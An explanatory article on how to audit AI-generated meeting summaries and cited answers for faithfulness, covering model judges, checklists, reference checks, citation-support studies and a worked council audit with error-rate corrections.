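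For news summaries, giving a judge the source improved its precision (the share of its complaints that point to a real error), but adding a good reference summary removed 82% of that improvement, probably because the judge treated acceptable differences from the reference as faults. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as one given all of it. An auditor could therefore use a judge to check a claim from a long meeting against a few well-chosen passages, provided that the selection doesn't leave out a condition stated elsewhere.

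### How a checklist sets the pass rate

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, found that changing the checklist affected how strict or lenient the verdicts were far more than replacing the judge did. They usually required a text to pass every check, so small error rates compound. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of sound summaries, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the sound summaries will pass, even though no single check would look faulty on its own.

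In a test on RAGTruth, a set of answers and news summaries that people had labelled as faithful or not, a Claude judge with three general checks passed 77.5% of the faithful texts and caught 92.5% of the unfaithful ones. With ten checks, it passed only 41.2% of the faithful texts and caught 95.0% of the unfaithful ones. Several of the added checks forbade light inference, which the human annotators had accepted. When the same judge got the ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful texts.

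The researchers also studied what happens when a model revises its own checklist. They first had Claude Opus 5.5 revise a checklist using 46 human-labelled summaries of chats and meetings. The revised checklist passed 78.4% (40 of 51) of the acceptable summaries in a separate test set. They then had Opus review the checklist for gaps and ambiguities, without any labels. After one round, only 54.9% (28 of 51) passed. Opus wrote that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit". The pass rate fell because the new checks were stricter, not just because they were reworded, since the same checks gave similar results in different formats in other tests.

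Review could also make a checklist too lenient. In another task, a judge graded security reports, some of which omitted a real risk. Human labels had led Opus to add a check that the report mentioned every other real weakness. When Opus later reviewed the checklist, it deleted this check in nearly every case, once calling it "vague". The checklist then caught only 25% of the unexpected omissions in one run and 8% in another, down from 100%. Without a checklist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that lacked an important finding, and Opus passed 75%. A judge asked in general terms whether a summary is good may likewise pass one that omits the councillor's condition, so the rubric needs an explicit check for conditions.

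All of these judges were Claude models, and they mostly agreed to within a few points when they used the same checklist. Models from different companies might not agree as closely.

A checklist can have high accuracy and still be unusable. One of the security checklists caught 98.6% of the flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of the correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which 90% of the reports were flawed, but only 52% on a balanced set.

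### How well the scores agree with people

Researchers test a measure by comparing its scores with human judgements of the same texts. The results vary considerably between kinds of text. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied one-line hotel highlights that a model wrote from longer descriptions. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) studied summaries of short chats. The figures below are correlations with human judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

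| Measure | Hotel highlights | Chat summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words found in the source | 0.63 | not reported |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Entailment, older model | 0.08 | not tested |
| Entailment, newer model | 0.67 | not tested |
| Model judge, whole summary | not tested | 0.16 |
| Model judge, one claim at a time | not tested | 0.47 |

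For the hotels, counting words did nearly as well as the best entailment model. This makes sense because the program compared each highlight with the hotel's own description, not with a reference summary, and many of the errors were details missing from the description. One false highlight promised views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai, and a program can flag that because the word "Hudson" isn't in the description. Schmidtová and colleagues warn that negation easily confuses such a count. It would also miss a dropped condition, since every word of "I'll vote for the budget tonight" is in the councillor's remarks.

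The highlights were also advertising. The researchers allowed unsupported praise such as "a local gem", so they didn't count a favourable tone as an error. The figure of 0.63 is therefore weak evidence of how well word overlap would detect a softened accusation.

In the chats, the judge did much better when it scored each point separately than when it scored the whole summary. Using its confidence in each verdict instead of a rating out of five raised the correlation further, to 0.578. Part of the advantage of scoring points separately may come from the study's design, because the human annotators had also scored that way and Malin and colleagues had averaged their marks.

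Schmidtová and colleagues also asked models to mark the exact words that were wrong. GPT-4o marked far too many errors, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked too few, though those it marked were accurate. In one set of hotels, GPT-4o marked 298 errors where two groups of people marked 144 and 161. The human marks were also unreliable. Only 24% of the paid annotators passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample of their marks found that slightly over half pointed to no real error. Still, the two models disagreed so much that at least one must have been wrong, and an auditor who had used only one of them wouldn't have known there was a problem.

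A judge's verdict can also change with the order of the source documents, which shouldn't matter. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, had GPT-4o judge summaries of long or multiple documents, then moved the most relevant documents to the beginning, middle or end. On one set of 90 news summaries, balanced accuracy was 52.2% with the documents in their original, random order and 60.0% with the most relevant first. In a set that small, a few changed verdicts could account for much of the difference, but the order made some difference on all five datasets.

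Wan and colleagues recommend testing each summary sentence against each document separately and keeping the highest score, so that the order of the documents doesn't matter. This lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy over eight datasets only slightly, to 63.3% from 64.1% when it judged all the documents together. However, a sentence that combines facts from two documents may fail even if it is right. Both averages are also poor, since guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the judges in Kumar's tests did better, but on different and mostly shorter texts.

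Wan and colleagues also found that the average of a summary's sentence scores agreed with human labels better than the lowest score did. This doesn't prove that averaging is the better measure, because Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often seem to give partial credit too.

Agreement between two automatic measures is even weaker evidence. In the medical competition, a score that matched keywords against reference notes correlated at 0.91 with the Gemma judge's faithfulness ratings across 21 systems. But *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* points out that both scores come from language models, because a language model wrote the reference notes.

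### Whether a judge shares the summariser's expectations

If a summariser replaces an unusual remark with a more likely reading, a judge model trained on similar text may also favour that reading and miss the error. For example, it might treat the manager's "don't" as a slip that the summary corrected.

Several results make this plausible. Malin and colleagues note that model judges tend to overestimate faithfulness. Ramnath and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on chatbot conversations and found them barely better than guessing at detecting changed meanings. Asgari and colleagues had a model test its own security checklist by writing sample reports and stating which should pass. A second model, acting as judge, agreed with it on at least 71 of 72 reports in every round, yet the checklist failed 94% of the reports that really were correct. The two models agreed because they shared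 a mistaken idea of what a good report contains. Sung and colleagues cite research in which judges favoured their own writing, and other research in which they favoured AI summaries over human ones.

Summarisers and judges can also share a weakness that depends on a passage's position rather than its meaning. Many models report the middle of a long source less faithfully, and on average GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge changed most when the most relevant documents were in the middle. A summary may therefore be more likely to misreport someone who spoke halfway through a debate, and a judge may be less likely to catch the error.

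By contrast, the judge that Zahraei and colleagues used agreed almost perfectly with human annotators, but it only had to decide whether a summary had altered one known claim. Judges may do worse when they have to find the altered claim themselves.

None of these studies directly tested whether a judge favours the likely reading. A researcher could do so with pairs of opposite errors. In one, the manager says "Don't send it to legal before Friday" and the summary says that she wants it sent by then. In the other, she says "Send it to legal before Friday" and the summary says that she wants it held back. Both summaries reverse her instruction, but only the first replaces an unusual wish with a common one. If a judge missed the first kind of error more often than the second across many pairs, it would share the summariser's bias towards the likely reading, and its scores would be least reliable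 for unusual remarks.

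## Checking a paraphrase against the passage it reports

Someone who has the transcript can usually determine whether a summary reports a remark correctly, regardless of a model judge's verdict. In a reference check, a person or a program finds the exact passage behind one claim in the summary and checks whether it supports the claim. This is slower than calculating a score, but it also shows what is wrong with a claim that fails.

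### Five questions

The checker asks five questions about each claim:

1. Existence: does the cited passage exist?
2. Speaker: did this speaker say it?
3. Subject: is it about this subject?
4. Strength: does it support the claim at this strength?
5. Surroundings: does the surrounding text qualify or withdraw it?

Checking in this order saves work, because how strongly a passage supports a claim doesn't matter if nobody can find the passage or if someone else said it. A program can usually check whether the passage exists and, if the transcript has reliable labels, who said it. Judging the strength of the support and the surrounding text takes a reader who can follow the argument.

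The faulty paraphrases of the councillor's remarks fail at different points:

| Faulty paraphrase | Fails on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She said: "I cannot back a budget that abandons our clinic." | Existence | The sentence isn't in the transcript. |
| "Councillors agreed that the consultation was a sham." | Speaker | Only one councillor said so. |
| "The budget goes to a vote tonight after a sham consultation." | Speaker | "Sham" was her word, but the sentence doesn't name her. |
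| "She raised concerns about the consultation." | Strength | She made an accusation. |
| "She vowed to bring down any budget without the clinic money." | Strength | She spoke only of her own vote. |
| "She supports the budget." | Surroundings | Her next words make her support conditional. |

None of these paraphrases gets the subject wrong, but "She called the budget a sham" would. It uses her word and matches the strength of her claim, but she was talking about the consultation. Mediaite's newsletter made this mistake when it attached Brian Stelter's real words to the wrong story.

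A paraphrase should be neither stronger nor weaker than the passage it reports. If the passage makes an accusation, a checker should reject "She raised concerns" as too mild, even though an entailment model may accept it.

A paraphrase that drops a condition may fail on strength or on surroundings, depending on where the citation stops. If the summariser cites the councillor's whole first sentence, the checker can see that "She supports the budget" is too strong. If it cites only "I'll vote for the budget tonight", the passage supports the claim, and the checker finds the problem only by reading on. A speaker may also take something back much later, so the checker should search the rest of the speaker's remarks for the same subject. If the councillor told the meeting an hour afterwards that "sham" was too harsh, a report of the accusation alone would mislead.

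### Matching a quotation

Much of the check is mechanical when the claim is a direct quotation:

1. Normalise the punctuation in both texts. Make curly quotation marks straight, treat all dashes alike, and ignore capitals, line breaks and double spaces, but leave the words as they are.
2. Search the source for the exact string. If the quotation contains an ellipsis or square brackets, search for each piece separately.
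3. If there is no exact match, look for an approximate one.
4. Confirm the speaker label on the matching turn.
5. Read the turns before and after it.
6. Go back to the audio where the transcript may be wrong.

Exact matches can still mislead if the quotation has a gap. The councillor said both parts of "I'll vote for the budget tonight ... the clinic money is in it", but the ellipsis replaces "but only because". The checker needs to read what was cut.

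Approximate matching often relies on edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives a simple score:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer string

Suppose the manager said "Don't send it to legal before Friday" and the summary quotes her as saying "Do send it to legal before Friday". The strings differ by three characters out of 36, so their similarity is 0.92, even though the instructions are opposite. A checker can use a high score to locate the passage, but a person has to decide whether the difference matters.

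If nothing in the source closely matches the quotation, it may be a paraphrase in quotation marks. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of errors in AI research reports, advise searching for paraphrases of a sentence's key terms, because the writer may have reworded the source. In the case of the invented quotation, a search for "clinic" finds what the councillor did say. The guidelines also tell annotators to check earlier sentences and the end of the report before deciding that a sentence has no citation.

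The turns before and after a matching passage show whether the speaker was reading someone else's letter aloud, answering a hypothetical question, joking, or speaking in character, as the preacher in *Price v. Stossel* was.

Transcripts need checking because speech-recognition software can drop a "not" or attribute an interruption to the wrong person. Replaying the whole recording would take too long, so a checker might replay passages where the verdict depends on a short word, a number or a name, or where people talk over one another. A checker who replayed only odd-looking remarks would miss errors that look normal, such as the manager's "Don't send it" transcribed as "Do send it". Replaying some ordinary-looking passages, chosen at random, would give the checker a chance of finding such errors.

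### The "according to" test

Researchers had checked summaries against their sources for years with varying instructions when Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a common definition. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary hearer would agree with a sentence of this form:

According to P, s

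Rashkin and colleagues had annotators first read a summary without its source and say whether they could understand all of it. Only then did the annotators see the source, which could be one passage or several, and judge whether it supported the summary. A reader who has the source open may not notice that a summary never explains who "she" is, because the source supplies the answer. Annotators were told to fail a summary that was misleadingly worded or left out important context, even if it was only slightly wrong. On news summaries, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 89% of the time.

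The test needs a small change for reported speech. "According to the transcript, the budget goes to a vote tonight after a sham consultation" sounds acceptable because "according to" restores the attribution that the paraphrase dropped. The checker should use the speaker's name in the test and separately confirm that the summary names the speaker.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated a similar test. Their benchmark, ALCE, gives a model a question and a collection of 100-word passages, and requires it to cite passages for each sentence of its answer. An entailment model then produces two scores:

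citation recall = share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, entail

citation precision = share of citations that belong to a supported sentence and aren't irrelevant

A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. Suppose a summary reads "She will vote for the budget only because of the clinic money, and she called the consultation a sham." It cites the councillor's first sentence, her last sentence and a comment about parking. Together, the passages support the claim, so recall is 1. Removing either of her sentences would leave half the claim unsupported, but removing the parking comment would change nothing, so precision is 2/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses partial support. If the summary cited her first sentence and her entire remark, the first sentence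 would count as irrelevant, although it supports half the claim.

About half of the answers that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave to open-ended questions in 2023 lacked full support. Those models are long out of date, but another experiment by Gao and colleagues is still relevant to reading citations. They had ChatGPT answer factual questions from memory, then had a program attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were nearly as correct as those written from the passages (38.3 against 40.4), but citation recall was 26.7% instead of 73.6%. A link that a program adds to a finished sentence may lead to a passage on the same topic that doesn't support the sentence.

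### Checking from the source to the summary

A reference check starts from the summary, as a precision score does, so it can't detect a remark that the summary leaves out. The summary "She will vote for the budget tonight, but only because the clinic money is in it" passes all five questions even though it omits her accusation about the consultation.

Gao and colleagues found the same weakness when they tried to cheat their own benchmark. They took the first two sentences of the passage that best matched a question, used them as the answer and cited the passage itself. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers scored poorly on correctness because they covered so little.

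To find omissions, the checker has to work from the source to the summary. She lists what each speaker said before she reads the summary, because reading it first would tend to shape her list. She then marks each item as reported, changed or missing in the summary, and decides whether the summary's readers need what is missing. For the councillor's remarks, this shows that "sham" is missing. It would also show that a summary of a debate had left out a speaker, which checking the summary's individual claims could not reveal.

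### Working links and supporting passages

AI search tools and research assistants usually put links beside their claims, which makes an answer look checked. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, treats as separate questions whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. It argues that the usual display of citations often shows only that the source exists, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

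Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether links exist. Across ten models and research agents, between 5% and 18% of web addresses didn't work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and the researchers classed these as invented. They describe the 3% to 13% range as a lower bound, but the true figures could be lower, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

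Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. The study didn't test whether the working pages supported the claims, and a model could replace a dead link with a live page that is no better as evidence.

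A harder test is whether the cited source supports the statement. SourceCheckup (2025) is a method for checking this in medical answers. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that, in an early version of the work, about 30% of the statements by a version of GPT-4 that could look up sources had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers weren't fully supported.

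A much larger audit covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. According to WashU (2026), researchers ran 55,393 searches in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims from the overviews against the pages they cited. About 11% of the claims had no support in those pages or contradicted them. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the searches, or about 7,600, so each overview averaged about 13 claims, including one or two that were unsupported or contradicted. The cited websites had higher credibility scores than the ordinary results for the same searches, so choosing good sources didn't guarantee faithful summaries.

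In another analysis of the same product, reported by The Decoder, the start-up Oumi found that the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, even as the answers became more accurate. The 56% doesn't contradict the 11%, because Oumi counted whole answers and the other researchers counted claims. If an answer makes seven claims and each has an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.89⁷, or 56%. The close match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how much the unit of counting matters.

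Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, studied research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. They had 14 models answer research questions and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
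|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of these models now have successors, but newer didn't always mean better, as the two Claude models show.

The gap between the last two columns is large, though the scoring may exaggerate it. A model judge gave no credit when support was uncertain, and the researchers had manually reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements. They also assumed that a link at the end of a passage covered all the unlinked sentences before it, so a sentence could be marked unsupported because of a page that the model had cited only for the next sentence. And they scored each claim separately against each of its links, so a claim with two links could be marked unsupported once even if one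 page fully supported it. For these reasons, the figures can't be compared directly with the 11% for AI Overviews.

The strongest result comes from varying the limit on tool calls for two of the models. With a maximum of two calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations supported their claims, but with a maximum of 150, only 17% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. (The paper gives the average drop as 42%, but it is 42 percentage points.) The share of links that worked and the share that were on topic both stayed above 92% throughout. An auditor who only opened the links and skimmed the pages would therefore have seen almost no difference between GPT-5.4's best-supported and worst-supported reports.

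Recording the answers separately makes errors easier to fix. The reviewers in *Prompt matters*, a study of medical chatbots, noted whether each source was genuine and whether it contained the information. One of their categories was for links that led to the wrong source, but one that still contained the information. These errors need only a corrected citation. If a real source doesn't contain the information, someone has to change the claim or find other evidence for it.

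### How often people misreport their sources

People misreported their sources long before chatbots existed. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources cited in medical writing may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

The best human baseline comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. In this field, a "quotation" is any claim that a paper credits to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% contain a major error. In one major error, a paper cited sources for a claim about memory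 in Korsakoff's syndrome, but those sources never mentioned the syndrome. In one minor error, a paper reported "42 abscesses in 40 patients" as 42 patients.

The studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The total also includes secondary quotations, in which a paper cites a review instead of the original research. These citations credit the wrong source, but the review may well support the claim. On the other hand, none of the studies counted claims that needed a citation but lacked one.

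Accuracy doesn't appear to have improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier meta-analysis, put the error rate at 25.4%, compared with 16.9% in the new analysis, but most of the difference comes from the method. Some studies report how many references they checked but not how many claims cited them, and the new analysis estimates the missing number. With the same adjustment, the studies in the 2015 meta-analysis give 17.0%.

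The 16.9% and 11% figures don't show that Google's overviews are more faithful than medical papers, because the claims differ in difficulty and the medical raters counted small slips and secondary quotations. But the baseline does show that people make errors too. Someone deciding whether to replace a human minute-taker with an AI should check both sets of minutes in the same way.

### Asking the speaker

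A transcript doesn't always show what someone meant. The manager's "Don't send it to legal before Friday" passes all five questions even if "don't" was a slip, and only she can say whether it was.

In participant checking, or member checking, qualitative researchers send interviewees a transcript, summary or interpretation and invite corrections. In their influential textbook *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Lincoln and Guba call this the most important way to make findings credible. But Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, found that interviewees' reviews added little to the accuracy of transcripts, and warned that interviewees might remove valuable material. Interviewees may find more to correct in a summary, which involves more interpretation than a transcript.

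In teach-back, a doctor asks a patient to explain in her own words what she has just heard. If the patient gets it wrong, the doctor explains again and asks again. The original speaker checks the listener's paraphrase, which tests understanding better than asking "Is that clear?" Schillinger and colleagues (2003), in *Closing the Loop*, recorded visits by diabetes patients with low health literacy and found that doctors checked understanding of only 12% of new concepts. Patients whose doctors did check tended to have better-controlled blood sugar. The study was small and observational, and doctors who check may also be better in other ways, so it can't show that teach-back caused the difference.

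The same method works for a summary. An assistant could ask the manager, "So legal won't see the contract until Friday at the earliest?" She would probably notice at once if that was the opposite of what she meant. Participant checking usually happens days later, when the speaker may have forgotten her exact words.

The speaker's approval does not prove that a paraphrase is faithful. Speakers may approve a version that flatters them, as the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues often did when a model made their opinions sound more confident. They may also have changed their minds. If the councillor now prefers "flawed" to "sham", a report can keep both: "She called the consultation a sham, and later said that she should have called it flawed."

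The wording of the request can reduce the first problem. Asking "Which of these did you not say, and what is missing?" prompts the speaker to look for errors, whereas "Are you happy with this?" encourages her to approve. Showing her the transcript beside the summary also makes her less likely to rely on memory. The recording establishes her words, and she can then explain what she meant by them.

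### Quotations only, passage links and full checks

The ways of making a summary checkable differ mainly in who does the work and in what they miss.

| Method | Work for the checker | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summary made only of quotations | Very little, since a program can match the strings | Selective choice, missing context, missing speakers |
| Link from each claim to its passage | One short passage for each claim | Conditions outside the passage, omissions |
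| Full manual check in both directions | The whole source, plus every claim | Errors in the transcript, the checker's own mistakes |

Summaries made only of quotations do very well on the "according to" test. Rashkin and colleagues found that 99.4% of summaries from a system that copied text from news articles passed, compared with 87.2% from one that wrote its own sentences. Only 54.1% of the highlights that journalists had written for the same kind of article passed. Quotations make sense when the exact words may be disputed, but they read awkwardly and take more space, so the summary can include fewer speakers.

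Passage links allow freer writing and can cover every summary a tool produces. They work best when they lead to a few lines. Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages partly because people can verify them more easily than entire web pages. Onweller and colleagues mention a more precise Anthropic feature that links a claim to the exact characters in a document. But links only help if someone opens them, and a short passage may leave out a condition that follows it.

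A full check is the only one of these that finds omissions reliably, but it is slow. An hour of conversation produces roughly 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read before the comparison begins. This may be reasonable for a disciplinary hearing but hardly for every weekly meeting. Baethge and Jergas recommend that editors, reviewers and readers do spot checks, which take far less time and at least give writers a reason to be careful.

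Selective quotation is hard to detect with little effort because it passes every mechanical test. A summary of the councillor's remarks might quote only "I'll vote for the budget tonight". The quotation would match the source, the speaker label would be right and the link would open at the correct line. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries for a related reason: statements that are each supported can convey something false when combined. A summary could place "I'm against" directly after a colleague's proposal to extend the clinic's opening hours. Both quotations would be exact, but the councillor would appear to oppose the clinic whose funding had decided her vote.

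## How to run an audit, with a worked example

A reference check shows whether one claim is faithful. A council that wants to publish AI-drafted minutes also needs to know how often the tool misreports people and whether most of its errors distort what was said in the same direction. Two or three people can find out by checking a well-chosen sample using rules set in advance. Suppose a council has such a tool for its planning hearings, and a small team will test it on recordings of 40 past hearings.

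### The readers and the errors that matter to them

The team first writes down who will read the minutes and why. Residents will want to know how councillors voted and on what conditions, and a developer's lawyers may look for anything that sounds like a promise. For these readers, leaving out a condition is a serious error, but leaving out a joke is not. The team decides which errors are serious before seeing the summaries, because afterwards it might be tempted to call an error minor just because the tool made it often.

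Unsupported claims and omissions need separate scores, because a tool can do well on one and badly on the other. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, describe the system Cisco uses to test summaries for its Webex meeting software. They compared three OpenAI models on 114 meetings, including 34 city council meetings. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest average accuracy, though the differences could have been due to chance. GPT-5.1 clearly retained more of what the meetings covered.

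Omissions can be the larger problem. Columbia Journalism Review's *I tested how well AI tools work for journalism* reports that long AI summaries of local-government transcripts contained about half the facts in human-written ones. The tools are from the GPT-4o era, so the share may be different now.

### Choosing what to check

For each hearing, the team traces ten claims from the summary back to the transcript and checks whether ten statements from the transcript appear in the summary.

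The statements should cover different topics and speakers, and come from the beginning, middle and end of the hearings. They should also include short turns, which are easy to overlook. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues point out that a turn as short as "I don't consent" can be legally binding.

The sample should include extra unusual, hostile, conditional and incoherent statements, because a random sample may contain too few to measure how faithfully the tool summarizes them. Searching for "unless", "only if" and "provided that" finds many of the conditional statements. To find unusual ones, a colleague can read part of the discussion and write down what she expects the next speaker to say. If the speaker says the opposite, she lists the statement as unusual. Whoever selects the statements shouldn't have seen the summaries, because they may pick ones they know the tool got wrong.

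The extra weight has to come out again when the team estimates an overall rate. Suppose these difficult statements make up a tenth of what people say, but half of the sample:

| Statements | Share of all statements | Checked | Misreported or missing | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Difficult | 10% | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The sample contains 48 errors in 400 statements, or 12%, but weighting each group's error rate by its share of all statements gives an overall estimate of 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%. The team should also publish the 20% rate for the smaller group, because the overall figure doesn't show it.

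### Writing the coding guide

Coders answer yes-or-no questions more consistently than they give ratings. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting minutes, two annotators made only yes-or-no decisions about single facts. Their kappa was 0.80 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.87) on whether the transcript supported a fact.

The same study used human-written minutes to define what was worth recording, so a true fact that the minute-taker had left out counted as unimportant. This is a poor standard for an audit of omissions, because the minute-taker may have left out the awkward objection too. Zhong and colleagues had two language models draft their reference records, which could contain the same likely readings as the summaries. The council's coders should decide from the transcript which statements the minutes needed to include.

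The guide can keep the yes-or-no question and ask for details only when the answer is no. For the claim "She supports the budget", a coder would write:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the source support this claim? | No |
| What is the fault? | Dropped condition |
| How serious is it for these readers? | Serious |
| Does it move her towards or away from the proposal? | Towards |
| Does it soften or harden what she said? | Soften |

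The last answer depends on how the team defines softening. One coder might call the claim hardened because it makes the councillor's support sound firmer, while another might call it softened because it leaves out her threat to vote against. The team could settle this by defining softening as making a speaker sound less critical or demanding.

The guide should also tell coders to ignore whether the speaker was right. Ramnath and colleagues told their annotators that a summary should be faithful to a conversation even when it contains factual or logical mistakes.

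The team tries the guide on a few hearings outside the sample, revises it, and then makes no further changes. Schmidtová and colleagues ran three pilots before their main evaluation. The team should also plant a few known errors to see whether the coders catch them.

Two coders then work separately, without seeing each other's answers, a model judge's verdicts or the version of the tool. The team calculates kappa from their original answers before the coders discuss disagreements. To save time, the team might give the 400 summary claims to a model judge and have the coders label all 400 statements, plus another 180 claims to test the judge. At three minutes an item, each coder would need about 29 hours.

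### Matched tests

Real hearings can show that the tool makes more errors with difficult statements, but not why, because such statements may also be longer or come from people far from a microphone. A matched test can isolate the cause by changing only one feature of a transcript, as Rickman did with gender in the care records.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | "Send it to legal before Friday." | "Don't send it to legal before Friday." |
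| Speaker | The chair calls the consultation a sham. | A resident calls it a sham. |
| Side of the dispute | The more detailed argument is for the scheme. | The more detailed argument is against it. |
| Likely or unlikely content | A developer asks for a quick decision. | A developer asks for a delay. |

The polarity test needs a second pair of sentences, because "Don't send it" is both negative and unlikely. In the second pair, the negative version, "Don't show the draft to the press", is the likely one. If the tool drops the "don't" equally often in both pairs, it has trouble with negation. If it mostly gets the unlikely versions wrong, it is biased towards the likely reading.

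Separating the likely reading from the favourable one takes four versions of a transcript. Suppose a resident ends a hearing either by thanking the planning officers or by accusing them of lying, after a discussion that was either friendly or bitter. After a bitter discussion, the accusation is the likely remark but still the less polite one. These invented error rates show what each explanation predicts:

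| Remark | Earlier discussion | Random error | Leaning to the likely reading | Leaning to the favourable reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | Friendly | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Thanks | Bitter | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| Accusation | Friendly | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| Accusation | Bitter | 6% | 3% | 12% |

A team that tested only friendly discussions couldn't tell the last two columns apart. Real results will be messier, and a tool may show both tendencies at once.

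The edited transcripts have to make sense. If the manager now says "Don't send it", a colleague can't go on to reply "Fine, they'll have it tomorrow." Someone who doesn't know about the test should read both versions and report anything odd. The team should also run each version several times, because a model can give different summaries of the same text. They should use many transcripts, because fifty runs of one pair only show how the tool handles that pair. If the tool accepts only audio, the team will have to record both versions with the same voices.

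### Correcting a judge's count

Back in the main sample, the model judge flags 60 of the 400 summary claims as unfaithful, or 15%. Some of these flags are false alarms, and the judge will have missed some errors. Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of faithful claims that it passes. The share it flags is therefore:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

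Suppose the coders' 180 extra claims include 80 unfaithful ones, of which the judge flags 60, and 100 faithful ones, of which it passes 92. Its sensitivity is 0.75 and its specificity 0.92. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.15 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 10.4%

So about 42 of the 400 claims are unfaithful. The judge flagged about 31 of them, along with about 29 faithful claims, which means nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

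Rogan and Gladen published this correction in epidemiology in 1978, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to model judges and gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both samples. For the council's figures, that interval runs from 0.2% to 18.9%.

Most of the overall interval's width comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity. The judge wrongly flagged 8 of 100 faithful claims, so its long-run false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. At 15%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. If the coders labelled another 300 faithful claims and the specificity stayed the same, the overall interval would narrow to about 4% to 17%.

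The coders could have got a narrower interval without the judge, by labelling 180 randomly chosen claims from the summaries. If they had found the same error rate, the interval would have been about 7% to 16%. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when about half of the answers are right. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none gave more precise results than the same number of human labels used directly. For a fairly uncommon error, a judge is more useful for finding examples to read than for measuring the rate.

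If 10.4% of claims are unfaithful, the coders would also have to label about 770 random claims to find the 80 unfaithful ones. They could plant errors instead, but planted errors may be easier or harder for the judge to detect than real ones. Using only errors that the judge has already flagged would be worse, because it would make the judge's sensitivity look perfect.

### Comparing two tools with one judge

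The judge's error rates may differ between tools, even if the judge and its instructions stay the same. Suppose Tool A gets 10% of its claims wrong and Tool B 14%, but B's errors are vaguer, so the judge catches only 50% of them, compared with 75% of A's. With a specificity of 0.92 for both tools, the judge flags 14.7% of A's claims and 13.9% of B's. If the team corrects both figures with the sensitivity it measured on A, it estimates error rates of 10.0% for A and 8.8% for B, and buys B even though B makes more errors.

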